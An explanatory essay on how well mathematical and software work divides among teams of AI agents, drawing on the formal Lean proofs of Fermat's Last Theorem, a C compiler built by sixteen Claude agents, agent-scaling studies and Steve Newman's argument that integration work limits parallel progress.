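Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. The formal version must include even the obvious steps that human readers fill in for themselves, and Wiles also relied on many earlier results that nobody had formalized. A project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has funding from 2024 to 2029, and aims in that time only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

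A much simpler proof shows how the pieces depend on one another. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, one can use two lemmas about whole numbers:

- Lemma A: every number above 1 has a prime factor.
- Lemma B: the number n! + 1, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any number from 2 to n.

By lemma A, n! + 1 has a prime factor. By lemma B, that factor is larger than n. So for every n, there is a prime larger than n.

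In the dependency graph, arrows run from lemmas A and B to the theorem. Three people can still write the three proofs at the same time, because the final argument uses only the lemmas' statements, not their proofs. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so the third person can have Lean check the final argument while the other two are still working.

### Eleven days with dozens of agents

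Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Tianyi Peng, a researcher there, directed dozens of Claude agents, which worked from August 7 to August 17 and generated about six billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the community library it builds on. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, each used in only one file. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. The agents also adapted 106 files from the Imperial College project and one other.

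Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from Peng's lab at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work. Even so, about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, came from these attempts.

The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group had built. It keeps a shared graph of statements and links each one to the smaller statements its proof uses. Any agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones or ask which unproved statements are ready to work on. Because the graph is externalized state for the whole team, an agent whose history has become too long can look up where the project stands. It can also search plain-language descriptions of the statements to see whether someone has already proved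 what it needs.

The platform also changed how the agents stored their work. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain why large teams have trouble with shared files. When one agent changes a lemma, even just its proof, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with one another. Many projects therefore send all changes through one queue, which becomes the bottleneck in large teams. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used such a queue in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, where thousands of agents formalized material from 26 textbooks.

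A queue adds a long chain of steps that the mathematics doesn't require. If merging each of the 29,511 theorems took one minute, merging alone would take more than 20 days, however many agents there were. Prove2Me avoids this by keeping each statement in a separate file from its proof. Other proofs import only the statement, so when an agent rewrites a proof, no other agent has to recompile anything.

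Keeping the pieces separate let more agents write at once, but they wrote more in total. Roughly 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact duplicates of statements elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies.

### Building on lemmas that nobody has proved

Chen and colleagues use the term "proof-sketch" for a proof that imports other statements, including unproved ones. Once agents have proved all the imported statements, the platform automatically marks the sketch's own statement as proved.

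Suppose ten lemmas form a chain in which each proof uses the lemma below it, and each lemma takes an hour to state exactly and eight hours to prove. If every proof has to wait for the one below, the chain takes 10 × (1 + 8) = 90 hours. If agents first settle all ten statements one after another and then prove the lemmas at the same time, it takes 10 × 1 + 8 = 18 hours. The work is 90 hours either way, but the span is a fifth as long. If the team starts with all ten statements, the span is eight hours.

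Agents used this freedom in the Fermat run. By the ninth day they had completed all sixteen steps of one part, the Eichler–Shimura congruence, although a foundational result those steps depended on was still unproved. At 10 p.m. on August 17, an agent proved the last open statement in the graph. Within seconds the platform marked every statement that depended on it as proved, including two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem.

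The agents could not predict which branch would finish last. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Another agent had estimated a few days for a lemma, but it needed a theorem that the project had expected to take months. Kelley and Walker's method finds the critical path from the expected duration of each job, so with estimates this poor it would often have picked the wrong path.

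Building on an unproved lemma is risky because the lemma may be false. If someone had written lemma A as "every number has a prime factor", the proof about primes would have rested on a false statement, since 1 has no prime factor. This is easy to repair by adding "above 1" to the lemma and one line to the final argument showing that n! + 1 is above 1. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in a smaller project. One agent built a proof on a lemma that a second agent disproved, and the first agent then added the missing boundary condition.

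If the corrected lemma no longer supports the theorem above it, that theorem may have to change, and so may the theorems that use it. In the ten-lemma example, suppose an agent discovers after 18 hours that the fifth statement is false. If the team has to redo only that lemma and the proof directly above it, the statement takes another hour and the two proofs take eight, for a total of 27 hours. The total is higher if theorems further up also have to change.

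In the Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before other agents worked on it. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and proved the whole branch by 12:54 p.m. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing about a case without computing it. Another agent then computed that case and disproved the lemma. No agent had yet written a proof that used it.

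A false lemma could waste time but could not make the final result false, because Lean would never accept a proof of it. Circular proofs could still pass, though, because Prove2Me checks each proof against only the statements it imports. If two proofs each relied on the statement the other was meant to prove, both would pass even though they proved nothing. The agents therefore planned to confirm during the final check that the graph had no loops. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project the day after.

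### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

In November Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. In the setup described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), one agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask about anything unclear. The team had no other instructions on how to organize itself, though the harness reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to keep going.

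This team did not have Prove2Me. Each agent worked in its own isolated virtual machine with Lean, Mathlib, a command line and a file editor. The agent wrote proofs on its own branch of a shared code repository and submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents coordinated through a Postgres database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. Anthropic chose a database because it can handle a thousand agents writing at once and because Claude could already use one.

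Running the agents on separate machines also mattered. When they shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Formulas for work and span don't include these limits.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Elapsed time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
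| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Statements supplied | the final theorem | the final theorem and 59 milestones |
| Proofs carried over from earlier runs | about 7% of the lines, without boilerplate | 47 lemmas |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | database and code repository |
| Human direction | occasional comments | none during the run |

### How much did the extra agents help?

The second team was about nine times as fast as the first, which took eleven days (264 hours). The number of agents grew by a larger factor, about 42 if "dozens" means 24 agents and 10 if it means 100.

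The second team was faster partly because it wrote a third as many tokens, which would have made it three times as fast even at the first team's pace. It also wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, compared with 23 million for the first team, so the extra agents account for at most a factor of about three. The newer model may explain some of that factor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts its output speed at up to 30% above that of Fable 5.1, which was roughly comparable to the model in the first run. Removing the full 30% gain would leave a factor of about 2.4.

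As in the MirrorCode run, the elapsed time sets an upper limit on the span. The chain the second team followed took at most 28.7 hours at the speed these agents work. This limit applies only to a team that starts with the same statements and lemmas. Without them, the only limit comes from the first run, which took 11 days and reused some earlier work.

A lower limit requires an estimate of the work. If the first team had 50 agents that were always busy, it used 13,200 agent-hours. Reducing that to a third, in line with the drop in tokens, gives 4,400 agent-hours for the second run, which 1,000 agents could complete in 4.4 hours if the work divided perfectly. Assuming 24 or 100 agents in the first team instead gives 2.1 or 8.8 hours. On these assumptions, the second run took 20 to 27 hours longer than it would have if the work had divided perfectly.

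By Brent's bound, the span must be at least that long if no agent ever stood idle while a piece was ready. That condition almost certainly failed, because helpers had to find out what needed doing, learn the background to each piece and sometimes wait for the lead. Like METR's "team time", the extra 20 to 27 hours include both dependent steps and coordination. Separating the two would require a log of when each piece became ready and when an agent started it. Delays between those moments come from coordination or a shortage of agents, not from the chain of dependent steps.

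The number of agents also seems to be a poor guide to speed in other projects. In Chen and colleagues' list, 30,000 agents formalized a textbook on algebraic combinatorics in seven days and 130,000 lines, while six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days and 151,000 lines. The 30,000-agent project used an older model and short-lived agents, and Chen and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of better models from that of their platform.

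The two Fermat runs have the same problem, because a better model may find shorter proofs and make fewer false starts, which reduces the work and possibly the span. Less copying explains only part of why the second proof is shorter. Of the 13 million lines in the first proof, about 2.5 million were generated boilerplate and roughly another 2.6 million were copied. The remaining 8 million or so are still four times the length of the second proof.

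The list of statements may matter even more. Its 60 statements are far fewer than the 29,511 theorems in the first proof, but they mark the main stages of the argument, and Anthropic also supplied the definitions they use and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The first team had to work out these stages itself, though it could follow published accounts of the proof. The second team could start on all 60 statements at once, as in the ten-lemma example when someone supplies the statements. Each statement still needed about 31,000 lines on average, so the team had a lot of work to divide.

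The second run therefore shows that a thousand agents can coordinate on a project using general tools, given a good outline. It doesn't show that they could have produced the outline, or that a thousand were much better than a hundred. Running the same model on the same 60 statements with teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would show how much each increase in team size helps.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

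The startup Axiom Math finished a larger formalization in October. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

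This is 3.3 times the length of the first Fermat proof in 2.2 times as many days. If the two teams were of similar size, the larger proof took less time per line, so its longest chain can't have grown much faster than its length. But lines of Lean are a crude measure of work, and people also supplied more of the plan. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the project had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The tasks averaged more than 110,000 lines each, so agents still had to divide them further.

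According to Huxiu, the project also ran into a false key claim in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that closes the gap. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Mathematicians had relied on it for 40 years, and their later results still hold because they used only the statement of the theorem, not the faulty proof.

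### Does discovery divide as well?

In both Fermat runs, the agents knew that a proof existed and roughly how it went. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares a mathematician on a shared Lean project to a program manager who sets the architecture while others "fill the holes". Agents have no such architecture to work from when nobody has a proof yet.

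This makes it much riskier to build on unproved lemmas. Suppose a plan needs 20 lemmas to be true. If they come from a published proof and each has a 99% chance of being true as written, the plan is sound 82% of the time. If a researcher is guessing and each lemma has a 90% chance, the plan is sound only 12% of the time. A team can still work on all 20 at once, but it will often discard much of the work, and what it learns from one failed lemma may determine which to try next.

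Another way to divide discovery is to have many agents each try a different approach to the whole problem. If each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one finds it about 10% of the time with 100 agents, 63% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. Automatic checking makes this practical, because people don't have to read thousands of failed attempts to find the one that works. But extra agents help little if they all miss the same ideas, just as extra votes did not help with the Hanoi-style puzzles where a model was usually wrong.

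OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows that a large team of agents can make a major discovery quickly. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents found the result in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. From wherever the agents started, the chain of steps to the discovery took at most 88 hours, but one run can't show how much longer 1,000 agents would have taken.

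The starting point is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents had the method from the start, their task was closer to filling in an outline.

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was organized very differently, at least on the human side. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) credits it to Alpöge working with Anthropic's internal Claude models. One person guided the work, but the models may have run many agents in parallel, so the proof is weak evidence that discovery is hard to divide among agents.

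The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows a clearer contrast between finding an error and repairing it. After Wiles presented his first version in June 1993, several mathematicians checked it, and within about two months one of them found a serious gap. The repair took Wiles another year, part of it working with his former student Richard Taylor, and came from an approach Wiles had abandoned earlier. More referees might have found the gap sooner, but it is much less clear that more mathematicians would have sped up the repair.

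Agents have followed a similar division between finding and checking. In Anthropic's account of work on the Riemann zeta function, Claude found a new result and then had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions and prove the result again from scratch. The subagents could do these checks at the same time, but only after Claude had found the result.

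## A C compiler by sixteen agents: when work stops dividing

The Fermat teams could divide their work because an agent can build on a lemma knowing only its statement. The parts of a program depend on each other in less visible ways. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a software project from early 2026 that divided easily until the agents reached one large task, on which 16 agents got no further than one would have.

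Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked the agents to write a C compiler that could build Linux. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code without internet access. They read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The total cost was just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

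### Claiming tasks and merging code

The team had no lead agent, and the agents could not message each other. Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file with a name such as "parse_if_statement" to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the system that stored the shared code, forced the second to choose something else. After finishing, an agent combined its changes with everyone else's, sent the result to the shared copy and deleted the text file. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could resolve the conflicts themselves.

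The harness then started a new session in a fresh container. The agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

Carlini put most of the effort into tests and other feedback, since an agent without a supervisor needs some way to tell whether it is making progress. A compiler test suite contains hundreds of independent tests. If one test fails because the compiler mishandles "if" statements and another because it mishandles division, two agents can fix the bugs at the same time, and each can check its fix with its own test. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it would notice if a change broke something that used to work. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent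 took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and worked on getting it to compile.

### The Linux kernel as a single task

Compiling the kernel, the core of Linux, was like the debugging job with hidden faults. There was no list of separate failures, so the agents could only compile the whole kernel and see whether it worked. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes.

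Carlini made the work divisible with GCC, a long-established C compiler. A C compiler translates each source file separately, so a kernel can combine files from two compilers. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten tests.

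Suppose the new compiler mistranslates 20 of the kernel's files. If it compiles the whole kernel, every agent sees the same failure. If it compiles a random 5% of the files, each build contains one bad file on average, and two agents with different samples will usually be looking for different bad files.

Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, which made them harder to isolate. A random 5% sample of the files includes a given pair only about one time in 400, compared with one time in 20 for a single file. Finding the pairs required delta debugging, which systematically shrinks a failing case until only the parts that cause the failure remain.

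The goal stayed the same, but the work became divisible because GCC could stand in for every part that an agent wasn't testing, much as "sorry" stands in for a missing proof in Lean. The agents in MirrorCode also had a finished program to check against. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have no such substitute, and its agents could get stuck on one bug at a time for much longer. Carlini, rather than the agents, came up with the idea of using GCC to make the work divisible.

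### What the compiler still can't do

The compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processors and compile the game Doom, but it has several faults. On x86 processors, Linux needs start-up code for an old 16-bit mode, which must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version takes up more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still have bugs. It fails on some projects, and its own Rust code is well below an expert's standard. Even with every optimization turned on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimization turned off, although Carlini had made one agent responsible for efficient output.

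Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but didn't fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke something that had worked. More agents would probably not have helped much, because efficient output and a clean design are properties of the whole program, not hundreds of separate failing tests that agents can divide among themselves.

### Equal budgets for one agent or several

Carlini did not report giving the same job to a single agent, so the project can't show how much the other 15 helped. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on much smaller tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five designs:

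- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages with each other.

All designs had the same instructions, the same tools and the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A team therefore had to share what a single agent could spend alone. The average success rates were:

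| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
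| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Teams gained most on financial research, where the centralized design raised success by 81% relative to a single agent. In one such task, one agent read news and regulation, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

On PlanCraft, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team split this task among three agents, although only the third agent's job, the crafting, was necessary. The first looked up the recipe, and the second checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

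Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination overhead. Across all the benchmarks, single agents took an average of 7.2 turns and centralized teams took 27.7. A budget of 4,800 tokens therefore gives a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a team about 170. Their fitted curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, and they conclude that a fixed budget leaves too few tokens per turn beyond three or four agents.

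This conclusion depends on how small the budget was. In the compiler project, an average session produced about 70,000 tokens. In the long automated research runs of *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), coordination used less than 1% of the tokens. Messages take up a large share of the tokens in a task of three steps but can take up a small share in a task of thousands.

### Was the sequence to blame?

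Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and PlanCraft to PlanCraft's strict order of steps. But the diorite wall takes only three steps, so a long chain can't explain why the teams did badly. The task was too small to be worth dividing.

Another possible explanation is how well a single agent did alone, which in their own statistics was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents seldom helped. Single agents were above that rate on PlanCraft and below it on financial research. But this can't be the whole explanation, because single agents did about as well on SWE-bench as on PlanCraft, and better on WorkBench, yet teams did at most 15% worse on either. Something else makes PlanCraft especially unsuitable for teams, and a plausible candidate is that its tasks were divided needlessly.

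The study doesn't independently measure how divisible each benchmark is. It gives each one a complexity score, but that score partly reflects how badly teams did, so it can't explain why they did badly. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

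### Which pieces to keep together

The cost of coordination also depends on where an operator divides the work. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, express this as a formula for programming projects:

total cost = longest chain + α × handovers

The longest chain is measured in working time, including the time a piece waits while its agent is busy with another. The handovers are the total overhead of all dependencies between agents, and α is their weight.

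Suppose a program has four files, A to D, that take ten minutes each. B depends heavily on A, and D depends heavily on C. If different agents write the two files in either pair, the handover costs eight minutes. D also needs one small detail from A, which costs two minutes to hand over. With α equal to one, the totals in minutes are:

| Division | Longest chain | Handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
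| One agent writes everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Two agents: A and B, C and D | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Two agents: A and D, C and B | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Four agents: one file each | 20 | 18 | 38 |

Four agents are barely better than one, because the longest dependency chain is two files however many agents there are, and every dependency now requires a handover between agents.

Yang and colleagues built a system that keeps closely linked files with the same agent. On ten small Python projects, it passed 68.1% of the tests, compared with 56.8% when the files were written one after another. It was also 1.81 times as fast and 28% cheaper. On 18 larger projects, a system that simply split the work by file was 1.56 times as fast as writing them one after another but cost 60% more.

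### Teams of newer models

Kim and colleagues reran one of their benchmarks, on web research, with GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models. Single agents scored between 34% and 45%, and the best team designs scored between 48% and 50%. The weakest single agents gained the most, which fits the original pattern, but results from one benchmark can't confirm the contrast between financial research and planning.

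Other 2026 studies use different tasks, and their results depend largely on whether the team gets extra compute. With equal budgets, teams rarely win. *PACE* (2026) lists several such comparisons, including one by Ferreira and colleagues with 23 models and 5,500 runs, in which debate often tied with or lost to a simple majority vote. But every agent in a debate works on the same question, so these comparisons test the value of extra opinions more than that of dividing work. Extra compute doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute only matched a single agent, at 73.9%.

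Results are better on large programming projects. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programs that agents must rebuild from a working copy and its documentation. Teams of about five workers beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. They also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, since they made 44 to 140 tool calls per task, compared with about 20 for single agents. Because the budgets differed, some of the gain may come from the extra effort rather than the teamwork.

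With a fixed deadline and no limit on total compute, much larger teams can still help. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours for each of the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. Like Carlini's agents, these had no leader and claimed their own tasks. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of the five tasks, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128, but only to 55.1% with 1,024.

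Larger teams also reached the same result sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and eight agents by the 90-minute check. A single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. Quadrupling the team from 32 to 128 agents therefore roughly halved the time but used about twice as many agent-hours.

### Forty-five bug hunters and eighty game designers

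Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a job in which agents work side by side with one in which they rely on each other.

In the first job, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, but an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that searched assigned parts of the code without contact found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the team's finds were in code the separate agents had not been assigned, and excluding those, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. The team also developed specialties and built its own tools. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods together found more than either alone.

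For the second job, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Parts of a game rely on each other, and the dependencies change as the game grows. Anthropic tried three ways of organizing the groups:

- The agents formed their own teams.
- The prompt specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing.
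- One agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest.

The choice made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, steep learning curves, and speeds unsuited to people. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, so the quality of the games is weak evidence about coordination.

The records of how the agents combined their code are more informative. Agents proposed each change as a "pull request", which becomes part of the game only when someone merges it into the main version. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. In smaller groups, they had merged a larger share. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own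 files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

Opus 4.6 had also written the C compiler, with 16 agents merging their changes for two weeks. The compiler team was smaller than most of the game groups and had more time, so the comparison is rough. The team also had a way to claim tasks and a large set of tests that showed when a merge had broken something.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices, which adds to the conflicts. When 30 agents started an early version of the game at the same moment, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". People starting a project would probably spread out more without being told to. Having agents claim tasks prevents some of this duplication, but Carlini's agents still all worked on the same kernel bug.

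### Limits of the task and limits of the models

More agents help when several pieces of work can start at once, each piece has its own check, and the agents need to share little information. If the job is small or a single agent already does it well, extra agents mostly add cost.

Some of these limits come from the task itself, as when one fault hides another, but they still depend on what the agents have at the start. On ProgramBench, where agents must first discover what a program does, Samway and colleagues found that extra workers helped most with planning. Assigning 16 workers to write code worked no better than assigning four, because the lead agent had more files to combine. On Commit0-Lite, which supplies each project's layout and tests, extra workers helped most with writing code.

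Other limits come from current models, and some have already eased. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents at the time lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. Sonnet 5's results on the game suggest that newer models can share code with fewer conflicts, though Anthropic did not measure how much that improved the product.

Another Anthropic experiment separates the difficulty of a decision from the difficulty of sharing information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and when combined, these favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, because agents didn't share their facts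 or gave way to the apparent consensus. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time.

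## Writely and Scalyr: the work that joins tasks into a project

In Anthropic's experiment with split information, every fact existed before the agents began to talk, but in a long project, workers discover much of what the others need to know only by doing the work. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, written in late 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman argues that an AI could therefore do every task on a project's list and still fail at the project. The list omits the integration work of dividing the project, keeping its parts consistent, and revising the whole as workers learn from the parts.

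### One person-year and a hundred

In 2005, Newman, Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter spent about four months building the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs. Newman wrote the server that stored the documents, Carpenter built the toolbar and other controls, and Schillace made the web page that connected everything. Some of the work was difficult, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it, but the three could keep the entire system in their heads. They fixed problems as they came up, without worrying much about long-term consequences.

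Newman founded Scalyr in 2011. Over ten years, a team that grew to dozens of engineers put about 100 person-years into a system that searched huge amounts of log data to find faults in web applications. The system ran on thousands of servers, and the engineers could not keep up by fixing its problems one at a time. Someone had to read a month of problem reports, see what many of them had in common, and find one safe change that would prevent all of those problems.

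Midway through, Scalyr's largest customer left and the company struggled to win new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its main advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product. Building on that advantage took several more years. The team had to choose which parts of the system to change, break the changes into manageable steps, and test the plan's riskiest assumptions early.

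Newman uses this contrast to answer an argument for very fast progress, which is that an AI able to plan, divide tasks and correct its mistakes over a month can apply the same skills to a project of any length. He replies that the skills he had in 2005 would have failed at Scalyr, where dealing with problems as they arose, as Writely did, would often have done harm. At Scalyr he relied on lessons from large projects at Google and on years of experience with Scalyr's own system.

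This is one person's experience, and the two projects differ in more than length. The Writely team was building a prototype, while Scalyr had to keep a service running for paying customers. Scalyr may have needed some of the extra skills because it was running a service and a business, so a long project without customers might not need them.

### Dependencies that the task list leaves out

Newman's central claim is that an engineer who does a subtask not only writes code but also learns something, such as a quirk of the existing code or a handy way to test it. Some lessons are too small to matter alone, but 20 of them from different parts of the project may lead the engineer to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does the subtask and then loses its memory, the lesson is lost even though the code remains.

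The task list is missing some of the dependency graph's arrows. Suppose a plan lists 20 one-week tasks, none of which uses another's output, but what the team learns from each group of five changes how it should do the next five. The real depth is four and the real breadth is five, although the breadth appears to be 20. Twenty workers could complete the list in a week, but they would do 15 of the tasks without the lessons they needed and would have to redo some.

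These arrows are hard to detect even afterwards. If 20 small lessons together change a plan, deleting any one of them may make no difference, so Yuan and colleagues' deletion test could miss all 20.

Newman doesn't estimate how many such dependencies a typical project has. Scalyr evidently managed to divide its work despite them, since 100 person-years in ten years is an average of about ten people working at once. Dependencies missing from the task list mean that less of a project can be done in parallel than the list suggests, but many people may still be able to work on it at once.

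### Sixteen doublings

Newman expects AI to automate software engineering fully only when it can handle projects of 100 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200,000 hours. The best models on METR's chart at the time had a horizon of about two hours:

log₂(200,000 / 2) ≈ 16.6 doublings

Newman rounds this to 16. At seven months per doubling, the trend reaches 100 person-years around the start of 2035. He allows a few more years for agents to improve from a 50% success rate to full competence, and notes that a doubling time of four months would bring full automation forward to the early 2030s.

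Both inputs have since changed. The trend now needs 13.6 doublings from 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement on METR's earlier suite. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take 49 months, until December 2030. The projected date is about four years earlier than it was about a year ago.

Errors in the human completion times would not change the December 2030 date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The change in doubling time would move the date by up to five months, and the change in horizons would move it by about four.

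Both calculations assume that the trend continues through projects that may require different skills, so they don't address Newman's objection. A project of 200,000 hours is more than 6,000 times as long as any task in METR's earlier suite. The later doublings could take much longer if larger projects keep requiring new skills, but agents may not need most of those doublings if Cotra is right that large projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones.

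The date depends heavily on the longest piece that a single agent has to handle. Here are three possibilities for the same 200,000-hour project, starting from a 16-hour horizon in November 2026:

| Longest piece one agent must handle | Hours | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-week task | 80 | 2.3 | mid-2027 |
| Integration work, if it is 5% of the project and indivisible | 10,000 | 9.3 | September 2029 |
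| The entire project | 200,000 | 13.6 | December 2030 |

The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share. Even with a measured share, these dates would be for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's, which may not test integration work. Code can pass its tests and still fit badly with the rest of a project, and METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests.

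### Can agents write everything down?

The loss Newman describes depends on the worker forgetting. Cotra points out that agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. An agent could note every failed approach, every surprise in the code, and the reason for each decision. Carlini's compiler agents started every session with no memory and still made progress for two weeks, partly because they kept such notes.

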